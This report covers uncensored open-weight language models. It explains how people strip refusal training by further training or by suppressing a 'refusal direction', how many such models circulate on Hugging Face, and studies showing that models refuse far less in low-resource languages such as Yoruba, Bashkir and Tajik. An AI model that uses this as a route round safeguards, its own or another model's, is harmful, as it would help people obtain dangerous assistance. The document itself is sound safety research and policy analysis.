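# Uncensored open-weight language models in languages other than English and in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry

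## Open-weight models and the removal of their safety training

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of human writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them only through a website or an app. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, called weights, are published so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Before release, most developers train a model to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training, and people commonly call the result an uncensored model.

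Thousands of uncensored models are now free to download. Researchers have begun to test them on questions about hacking, pathogens and toxic chemicals, though much less often in languages other than English. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and even an unaltered model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in another.

### Weights, pretraining and refusal training

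A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The model has many layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. The program converts a question into numbers, passes them through the layers and predicts the next word or piece of a word. It repeats this a few hundred times to produce an answer. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can simply open the file and find the boiling point of ethanol or a rule against discussing nerve agents, because knowledge, grammar and behavior are mixed together in the same numbers.

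Developers produce a model's weights in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, in which the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of a model's knowledge of organic chemistry, Swahili or the Linux operating system comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to decline any requests.

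Post-training follows, and it takes less computing but a great deal of human labor. Developers show the base model examples of good answers, then reward it for outputs that people prefer and penalize it for others. Refusal training is part of this stage. Developers include harmful requests in the examples and reward the model for refusing them. They also have to choose which languages the examples are in. According to NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, "legions of workers" teach the big companies' models when to decline, but some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that models refuse innocuous ones.

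Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests. It is not meant to erase what the model learned in pretraining, and it mostly leaves that knowledge in place. A model's refusals are therefore very weak evidence of what it learned. A model that refuses to discuss a toxin may contain a great deal of information about it or almost none.

### What a download leaves behind

For a hosted model, refusal training is one safeguard among several. The company can filter questions and answers, typically with a smaller model (a classifier) that looks for signs of misuse. It can keep records, look for patterns across many conversations, and close the account of a customer who seems to be working toward something dangerous. If testers find a flaw, the company can patch the model for every user at once, or withdraw it. It can do all this because the model runs on systems it controls. The AI company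 Anthropic, for example, announced in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its hosted models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

Few of a developer's safeguards still work once a user has downloaded the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program that users can choose not to run. The model works without an internet connection, so the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. Refusal training is different only because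 it is part of the weights. Users download it with the model, and can then spend as long as they like trying to remove it on their own machines.

Publication is also irreversible, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Websites that host models can delete a copy, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has already saved or reposted the file still has it. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. If a company discovers after release that its model is better at biology than it thought, it can do little more than publish a warning.

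"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although journalists and developers often use them interchangeably. An open-weight release provides the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A fully open-source release would also include the training code and an account of the training data, under a license that lets people use them freely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none supplies the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outside safety researchers can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing which textbooks, in which languages, it was trained on. They have to prompt the model to find out, for example, what it can explain about virology in Turkish.

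Developers and governments still have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study the inside of a model they could never afford to train. Bengio and colleagues emphasize adaptation for minority languages. These often have little text and few tools available for training models, and their speakers may wait a long time if they depend on a distant company to serve them. But a developer who publishes weights cannot allow only beneficial changes, so the access that lets a university improve a model's Yoruba also lets someone else remove its refusals.

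### Removing refusals and getting around them

There are two broad ways to make an open-weight model stop refusing requests. One is to train it further, which overwrites its safety training. The other is to edit its weights directly. Many altered models are labelled "abliterated", which refers to a common kind of direct editing. Neither method requires repeating the pretraining, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. AISI describes removing safeguards from open-weight models as quick and cheap. It used to require a specialist, but Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that an inexpensive laptop and an internet connection are now enough.

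People also get harmful answers from intact models, meaning models as their developers released them, with refusal training in place. They do this with cleverly worded prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. NPR gives the example of a harmful request written as a poem. A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user has to find wording that works, the same wording may fail on another request, and if the model is hosted, the company may notice and close the gap. An uncensored model answers harmful requests without special wording. The change is permanent and passes to everyone who copies the file, including people who could not have made it themselves.

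A jailbreak study measures the strength of an attack against a model's defenses, so a poor result may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong words. An uncensored model has lost most of its defenses before the test begins, so the test chiefly measures what the model can do. Intact models do not always have strong defenses either. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, safeguards hardly impeded the work. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, but too inconsistently to hold up the tests. Removing a model's refusals can make little difference to the kinds of request it seldom refused when intact.

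Removing refusals does not teach a model anything new. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious users can also train a model further to make it better at a harmful task. That requires suitable material and some idea of what good performance looks like. Many uncensored models have had no such training. They are the original model without the refusals, so they lack any chemistry knowledge that the original lacked.

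"Uncensored" also commonly means free of political censorship. Some models from Chinese developers avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or repeat the government's account of them. People have retrained such models to discuss these subjects openly, and they call the results uncensored too. The retrained models may still refuse to write malicious software. Removing a model's safety refusals may also leave it repeating the official line, because that answer was never a refusal. The sections below use "uncensored" only for models without safety refusals, since only that meaning bears on weapons and hacking.

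Some people who want models without refusals have no wish to hurt anyone. Security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate them. The developer of one tool for removing safety training complained to NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable to ask. Even if these reasons are accepted, it is still useful to know what the models can do for someone who intends harm.

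### Willingness, competence and uplift

Removing an open-weight model's safety training can change a good deal if the model is able to answer correctly but refuses. It makes no difference if the model already answers every question, even when its answers are wrong. For example, a model might readily tell a student that burning one molecule of propane completely takes three molecules of oxygen, when it takes five. The student is then worse off than before she asked, because she now believes something false.

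Now suppose the tutor studies and gets the number right. This saves the student perhaps a minute if she has a textbook open at the page with the balanced equation, but if the only textbook is in a language she can't read, the tutor may be her only way to get the answer.

The case of the tutor shows the difference between three questions that people often confuse when discussing uncensored models: whether the model will answer, whether the answer is correct and usable, and whether it helps anyone more than the information they could already find.

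Researchers usually measure willingness by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Willingness is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers only have to separate refusals from other responses, and another language model can do this for them. It is also the easiest to read too much into, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can still score 100 percent by answering every request.

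Competence is harder to establish. Grading a dangerous answer properly requires an expert who knows the dangerous material, and the test itself would have to be kept secret. Researchers often use proxy tests instead, which ask harmless questions whose answers indicate hazardous knowledge without containing it. Even a good score on such a test does not show that a model could help a beginner, since an answer can be correct and still omit what a beginner would need to act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" for AI in general, meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

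Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful or closely related task with a model than with other resources. To measure it, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't, on a task that is similar to the dangerous one but safe to attempt. The result depends on what resources the group without the model has. A search engine and a good library help a lot in English, but perhaps much less in a language with few technical books. Someone who reads only that language might gain more from a mediocre model than an English speaker gains from a better one, or might gain nothing if the model handles the language too poorly.

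Policymakers use a related idea, marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that comparing each new release only with the previous one can make every increase in risk look small while the total grows large. The same warning applies to uplift. A study that lets its comparison group use last year's uncensored model will find less uplift than one that gives the group only books, and both results can be correct.

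The three questions don't cover the harm a model's tone could do. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a US counterterrorism research consortium, worries about this and described to NPR altered models that respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. For an isolated person already inclined to violence, the encouragement could matter even if the chemistry is wrong.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

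How competent an uncensored model can be depends first on the model it was made from, and the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a composite index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in early November, and this lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

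Open models may be more than three or four months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data.

Open-weight models also seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, shorter on brief, specific tasks and longer on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap had "broadly held" by December, but that capabilities had risen. On three new simulated networks, an open-weight model did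 about as well as a closed one from June. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It also cautions that its July results cover only hacking and should not be used to infer how far behind open models are in other areas.

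## How many uncensored models there are and how twenty of them behaved

Most people who want an uncensored model can download one from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Anyone with an account can post a model there on its own page, called a repository. Researchers count uncensored models by searching these repositories for the words people use to advertise such models.

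### Counting repositories

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 terms associated with uncensored models and found 8,608 repositories, posted from 1,303 accounts by September 9, 2025. These made up about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on the site at the time. The count is approximate, because the search term "roleplay" also matches storytelling models that may refuse as often as any other, and the search would miss uncensored models whose names and descriptions contain none of the terms.

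Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of these models. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who installs the same model on two computers may be counted twice. One intact model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads alone. Five of the 1,303 accounts that supplied the uncensored models received 60.6 percent of those models' downloads.

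Most repositories of uncensored models hold repackaged copies. The AI security company 10a Labs counted originals and copies in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It collected repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using search terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the results. GPT-5 rejected 30 percent of them as false matches. Of the 12,360 repositories that remained, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original. Most of the rest held blends of several models. A repackaged copy is usually a compressed version of the same model, with its weights rounded so that it takes up less memory and runs on an ordinary computer.

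More recent counts rely on the labels that makers attach to their models. NPR found over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 under three common labels for models without safeguards. These totals are lower than Sokhansanj's, but searching for a few labels finds fewer models than searching for 18 terms, so they don't show a decline. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, identified about 11,000 using a different method. Hugging Face hosted 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, so uncensored models are well under 1 percent of the total by any of these counts.

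### Makers and starting models

Uncensored models have multiplied mainly because they have become easier to make. In the 22 months before November 2025, 10a Labs counted roughly 89 new original uncensored models a month. Then an automated tool for removing refusals came out, and over the next four and a half months it counted roughly 338 a month. The number of makers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055, and 61 percent of them have published only one uncensored model.

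The models that uncensored versions are built from have changed too. In early 2024, only 1 percent of new uncensored repositories derived from models by Chinese developers. The share reached 55 percent by the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged between 43 and 51 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 80 percent of the Chinese total. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, since Qwen is popular with everybody. Sokhansanj, who saw the same shift, adds that Qwen models are strong in many languages and have thorough documentation for further training. If that is right, the typical uncensored model is probably better at languages other than English than it was in 2024, although neither study tested this.

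Makers also favor small models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, or weights, and a model that size fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. Such models are much smaller and usually less capable than the leading open-weight models, which trail closed ones by a few months. Uncensored versions of much larger models also exist.

### Applications

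A model by itself only produces text, so 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It found 1,643, of which 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and 16 percent were document-processing programs.

The company then sorted the same applications by intent. It classed 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, a group that covers hacking, fraud, writing malicious software and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75 percent ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes. The 25 percent and the 16 percent measure different things, so one can't add them together, and neither is the share of applications that help criminals break into computers. A cybersecurity tool may belong to someone testing their own company's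 network. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated generators of malicious software.

These percentages are uncertain because an AI classifier sorted the applications in one pass and nobody measured its error rate against human judgments. Few of the applications seem to be popular. The 1,643 applications averaged seven stars each on GitHub, where users star projects they like, for a total of about 11,600. But 110 of them connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with an uncensored model without installing anything, and GitHub stars would not reflect that use.

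The search was also weaker outside English. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off the results for common Chinese, Japanese and Korean terms. 10a Labs thinks this led it to undercount applications in other languages.

### Hosting rules and takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. Most uncensored models have no particular purpose. A maker may have removed a model's refusals on every subject at once, so that it discusses lock-picking or medieval torture as readily as ransomware.

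In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose maker had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. It left up the same maker's other uncensored models, including another altered GLM-5.3, as well as several models that other people advertise for attacks. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only that one. This suggests that a maker might avoid removal by writing a blander description, which would leave the model just as useful to an attacker.

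Even if Hugging Face enforced its rules consistently, deleting an original model would leave its copies online. One prolific maker has published 192 originals, which other accounts have repackaged about 1,800 times. Some copies are also outside Hugging Face's control, because people post them to the catalogue of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14 percent. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five models after a security researcher found that they carried malicious content, including a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control. Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama. Two of the five had been posted as "uncensored", so people looking for such models can become victims themselves.

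Hugging Face does have some leverage, since three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged copies. Action against those accounts would have a much wider effect than action against three makers. One of the accounts has disappeared from the site since 10a Labs collected its data, along with the 936 copies it had posted. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many survived.

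It is unclear how much the copies matter. Sokhansanj found that compressed versions made up nearly half of the repositories he could classify but only about 10 percent of the downloads, which suggests that most people download the full-size files. But the 10 percent figure is based on unreliable labels and excludes downloads from other sites.

Determined criminals could also remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this, but he told Stokel-Walker that being able to do it is different from having finished models available to everyone.

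### Testing twenty of them

Sokhansanj tested whether models that their makers label uncensored actually comply with harmful requests. He gave the same requests to 20 altered models that could run on a single high-end machine, and to five unaltered ones for comparison. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them. He avoided the standard public test sets because makers of uncensored models may have trained on them. Nearly all the requests were plain, without jailbreak tricks.

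The altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the intact models with 19.2 percent. One intact model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of R1, complied with 39 percent. The other four intact models averaged about 14 percent.

The article gives the number of requests as 50, but the published list has 49, and the scores fit 49 better. With 50 requests, every score would be an even number of percentage points, so a score of 39 percent would be impossible, whereas 19 out of 49 rounds to 39 percent. The error changes nothing important. Each request is worth about two percentage points, so a small difference between two models means very little.

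The altered models still refused, dodged or failed on one request in five. That includes errors, which made up 0.6 percent of all their responses, and nonsense, which made up 2.6 percent. Sokhansanj concludes from these low rates that a model can lose its safeguards without losing capability. The test shows that the models still wrote coherent text, but it doesn't establish that they kept their capability, because nobody graded whether the text was correct.

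### Scoring the answers

Sokhansanj had a judge model, GPT-5, classify each answer as a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an answer to a safer question than the one asked, partial compliance or full compliance. The compliance rate counts both partial and full compliance, so it includes answers too vague to be of much use.

To check the judge, he labelled 300 randomly chosen answers by hand and compared his labels with those of five candidate models.

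| Judge model | Same category as Sokhansanj | Same verdict on whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

In nearly a third of cases, the weakest judge disagreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied, so a study that used it without checking could have reported very inaccurate results. GPT-5 disagreed with Sokhansanj about the exact category in only two of 300 cases.

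The match is very close, but it is with only one person's labels. Sokhansanj defined the categories, adjusted the judge's instructions by trial and error and then did all the labelling alone. The check shows that GPT-5 applies the categories as he does. Another annotator might have drawn the lines elsewhere, for instance between a vague answer and an evasive one, and without a second set of labels there is no way to tell how often two people would disagree. The check also doesn't cover the errors that judge models make in other languages, because every request was in English.

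None of this threatens the main result, because reasonable people could dispute some of the answers but hardly enough of them to close a gap of 61 points. Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the study, provides a rough test. The judge was the DeepSeek model in the table, and the gap was still 55 points, with altered models averaging 74.1 percent and intact ones 18.8 percent. 10a Labs quotes the 74.1 percent, but the published figure of 80.0 percent is preferable because it rests on the better judge.

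The preprint's detailed figures are still useful, provided they are read with its choice of judge in mind. Full compliance averaged about 64 percent across the 20 altered models, ten points below the total that includes partial compliance. The models varied widely, from 96 percent compliance to 35 percent, and the least compliant one complied less often than the most compliant unaltered model.

### Size and type of harm

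Size had no clear effect on compliance. In the published ranking, a model with 14 billion parameters came sixth, ahead of many larger ones. In the preprint, one altered model of that size complied with 88 percent of requests and an altered model of 70 billion parameters with 57 percent. But those two models came from different developers and were altered by different people, so they differed in much more than size. The fairest comparison is between two Qwen2.5 models altered by the same maker. The larger complied with 82 percent of requests and the smaller with 67 percent, but this is only one pair, and the difference is seven requests. Sokhansanj thinks the technique and the training data matter more than size, which seems plausible, but a sample of 20 assorted models isn't enough to establish it.

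The type of harm made more difference. For the category Sokhansanj calls harmful instructions, compliance rose from practically zero in intact models to more than 75 percent in altered ones. Compliance rose least for requests for prejudiced content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove safeguards don't care much about that category, and their training examples concentrate on other kinds of refusal.

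Intact models were most willing to answer requests that he classed as socially harmful. Many of these requests are for political writing that Chinese rules restrict but that is legal in most other countries, so Western developers have no reason to train models to refuse them. Intact models from Chinese developers also answered them frequently, though less often than Western models did. Some of the 19.2 percent therefore consists of answers that the developers never meant to prevent.

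Comparisons between the narrower categories are nearly worthless because the categories contain so few requests. "Harmful instructions" has three. The preprint reports that compliance rose by only 20 percentage points for the Chinese categories of social stability and labelling of faked media, which have one request each, and by 80 points for commercial fraud. With five intact models, a different answer from one of them would change the starting rate in either single-request category by 20 points.

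### What the requests leave out

Of the 49 requests, 23 concern Chinese regulations, 14 concern EU law and 12 are general. They were a reasonable choice for a study about regulation, but they have little to do with weapons or hacking. Two are about breaking into government databases and two are about phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or bank details). Only one, about making an illegal drug, requires any chemistry. None concerns biology. The few that mention vaccines or Covid-19 ask for false or misleading claims rather than information about how a pathogen works.

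Five of the 49 requests touch on the subjects where uncensored models worry governments most, and the average of 80.0 percent is weak evidence about those five. It may be too high for them, because in the preprint the altered models from every family of base models complied less with the general requests than with the Chinese or EU ones. The general group contains the requests that almost anyone would call harmful, including the one about drugs. But it also contains several requests for prejudiced content, which the altered models complied with less often, so the lower compliance may be unrelated to how dangerous the requests are. The preprint gives a separate result for one of the two hacking requests, on which compliance rose by 71 percentage points.

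The 20 tested models also differ from the wider set of uncensored models Sokhansanj found. He chose them mainly by size and recency, taking what he judged the best representative of each family. The smallest has 14 billion parameters, so the test includes none of the 8-billion-parameter models that dominate his collection. At least half of the 20 derive from Qwen, whereas about half of the repositories he found derive from Llama, Meta's model family. Altered Llama models were among the least compliant in the test, so the average for all uncensored models on Hugging Face could well be lower than 80.0 percent.

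Every request is in English, which is the largest limitation for anyone interested in other languages. Even the 23 requests about China are in English, though some ask for posts on Chinese social networks or messages to Chinese bank customers. Altered DeepSeek models complied with 74 percent of the requests about China and 80 percent of those about the EU, but these figures don't show whether the language of a request affects compliance. Someone trying to scam Chinese bank customers would want the messages in Chinese and would probably ask for them in Chinese, which might make the model more or less willing to answer.

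## Refusal in seventeen languages, before and after its removal

Two studies show how much the language of a request affects whether a model refuses it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 572 harmful requests in 14 languages, before and after suppressing their refusals. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on one model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for a total of 17 languages.

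### Intact models

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate requests from public English test sets. They then translated the answers back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to identify refusals. The table gives the compliance rates of three intact models, made by Meta, Alibaba and Google, in nine of the languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
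|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Llama 3.1 answered about 11 of the 572 requests in English, 167 in Korean and 474 in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and neighboring countries. All three models complied most often in Yoruba, then in Korean, then in Japanese. Since three companies trained them separately, the matching order probably has something to do with the languages or the translations.

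Compliance also depends on the developer. Gemma 2 complied with harmful requests less often in Korean than Qwen2.5 did in English. Although Qwen2.5 comes from a Chinese company, it complied more often in Chinese than in English.

Machine translation may account for part of the pattern. To check the translations, the researchers turned the requests back into English and compared their meaning with the originals. Out of a maximum of 100, Dutch scored 91, Korean 84 and Yoruba 72. A request that loses some of its meaning may no longer sound harmful, so the model may not refuse it. This could have inflated the Yoruba rates, but most of the meaning seems to have survived, so translation errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 1.9 and 82.9 percent.

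### Low-resource languages

Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers, more than Polish, but it is a low-resource language, meaning that little text and few tools are available for training models in it. A common scale ranks languages from class 0, the least resourced, to class 5. English is in class 5, Polish in class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2.

Ivanova points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the original 14, so the Yoruba results might not hold for other low-resource languages. To check, Ivanova also translated the requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Qwen2.5 14B, a larger version of the Qwen model in the table above. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in one region of Russia, and Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

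| Language | Native speakers | Resource class | Compliance of intact Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

The model refused even less often in Bashkir and Tajik than in Yoruba. Compliance was higher in the less-resourced languages, but the number of speakers was a poor predictor. The model refused no more often in Tajik than in Bashkir, although Tajik has about eight times as many speakers. Resources don't explain every difference, since Llama 3.1 complied almost three times as often in Korean as in Thai, and Korean has at least as much text available.

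Muddled answers also count as compliance, so a rate of 92.0 percent in Tajik does not mean that the model gave useful help. In Belarusian, for example, the intact model scored 16 percent on a stricter measure, the rate of successful attacks, and about a third of the answers that counted as compliance were not successful attacks.

The translations are also less certain than those for the larger languages. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of these three languages, read all the translations using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

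### Removing refusals with English data alone

Earlier research had linked a model's refusals to a particular pattern in its internal activity. Wang and colleagues identified this pattern from English data alone, suppressed it and repeated the test in all 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply in every one, including languages unrelated to English and written in other scripts. Even Gemma 2, which had refused most consistently, lost its refusals. Its compliance in Yoruba, already 57 percent, rose to 87 percent.

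When Wang and colleagues started from German, Chinese or Thai data instead of English, compliance approached or exceeded 90 percent in the other languages in which the models had reliably refused. Japanese, Korean and Russian data also worked. They conclude that refusal relies on much the same mechanism in every language in which a model reliably refuses.

Suppressing refusal did little damage to Llama 3.1, at least in English. Its refusal rate fell from 99 percent to 2 percent, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. When the researchers suppressed an unrelated pattern as a control, refusals fell to 55 percent, but the model's score on a science exam also fell, from 52.4 to 32.8. A model may therefore refuse less often simply because it is damaged, so a rise in compliance is hard to interpret without a test of general ability.

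Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B, identifying the refusal pattern separately in four languages. Each row of the table below gives the compliance rates after removing the pattern identified from one language's data.

| Language of the data | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
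| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

### Correcting for the ceiling

With English data, compliance rose by 75 percentage points in Belarusian but by only 7 in Tajik. It would be easy to conclude that the removal hardly worked in Tajik. But the intact model already complied with 92 percent of the Tajik requests, so the rate could not have risen by more than 8 points. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the actual rise by the largest possible one, with the rates written as fractions of 1:

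(after − before) / (1 − before)

In Belarusian, compliance rose from 0.24 to 0.99 in Ivanova's rounded figures. The rise is 0.75 out of a possible 0.76, so the corrected effect is about 0.99, meaning almost every refusal disappeared. In Tajik, compliance rose from 0.920 to 0.991, which is 0.071 out of a possible 0.080, or 0.89. The intact model refused 46 of 572 Tajik requests, and the altered one refused 5. Removal based on English worked nearly as well in Tajik as in Belarusian, but the intact model refused far less often in Tajik.

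Conversely, a high compliance rate after removal can overstate its effect. When Ivanova used Tajik data, the altered model complied with 92.0 percent of Tajik requests, but the intact model complied at the same rate, so the corrected effect is zero.

The correction magnifies small changes when few refusals are left. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point, or about six requests, moves the corrected effect by 0.125. Ivanova reports a corrected effect of 0.13 in Bashkir for removal based on Belarusian data and describes it as weak but positive. But the margin of error for compliance after that removal runs from 86.9 to 92.1 percent, which includes the intact model's 87.9 percent, so there may have been no effect.

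### Why refusal found in Bashkir did not carry over

Removing refusal with Bashkir data barely changed compliance in English, which rose from 4.9 to 5.9 percent. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that Yoruba data gave poor results in most other languages. The Yoruba data worked somewhat better on Gemma 2, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

The likely reason is that the model refused too rarely for its refusals to be studied. If it almost never refuses Tajik requests, any difference in how it handles harmful and harmless ones will mostly come from something else, such as their subject or wording. Ivanova also found that activity related to refusal was strongest at different depths of the network in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, so part of the problem may be that the experiment measured activity at the wrong depth.

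Ivanova concludes that patterns from these two languages do not reliably change refusals in any language tested. This fits the Bashkir results better than the Tajik ones. Removal based on Tajik data raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7 to 71.9 percent and in English to 33.2 percent. The corrected effect in Belarusian was 0.63, larger than the 0.56 found in Tajik after removal based on Belarusian data. The Tajik data may have captured an imprecise version of the shared pattern, or the alteration may have damaged the model in a way that reduced refusals, as in the control test on Llama.

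### Recognizing a harmful request

One model answered 92 percent of harmful requests in Tajik, although models appear to refuse in much the same way in every language. Wang and colleagues explain that a model has to detect that a request is harmful before it refuses. The refusal step is shared between languages, but detection works less well in some of them.

The model recognizes harmful requests better in some languages than in others, but it uses the same mechanism to refuse in all of them. A harmful request in a language it handles poorly may therefore not trigger a refusal. Disabling the mechanism using any one language removes refusal in every language.

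Harmful and harmless requests in English formed two distinct groups in the model's internal representations at the point where refusal arises. In other languages, the groups were closer together, and the harmful requests that a model answered fell between them.

The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. For each request, let *a* be its average distance from requests of its own kind and *b* its average distance from requests of the other kind. The request's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and a language's score is the average over its requests. A request that is on average 4 units from its own kind and 5 from the other kind scores (5 − 4)/5, or 0.2.

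| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B (Ivanova) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.356 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 | |
| Korean | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.287 | |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 | |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 | |
| Belarusian | | | | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.085 |
| Tajik | | | | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | | | | 0.046 |

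English has the highest score in every model. Ivanova's results fit the explanation well, since separation falls from English to Belarusian to Yoruba and is lowest in Tajik and Bashkir, where compliance is highest.

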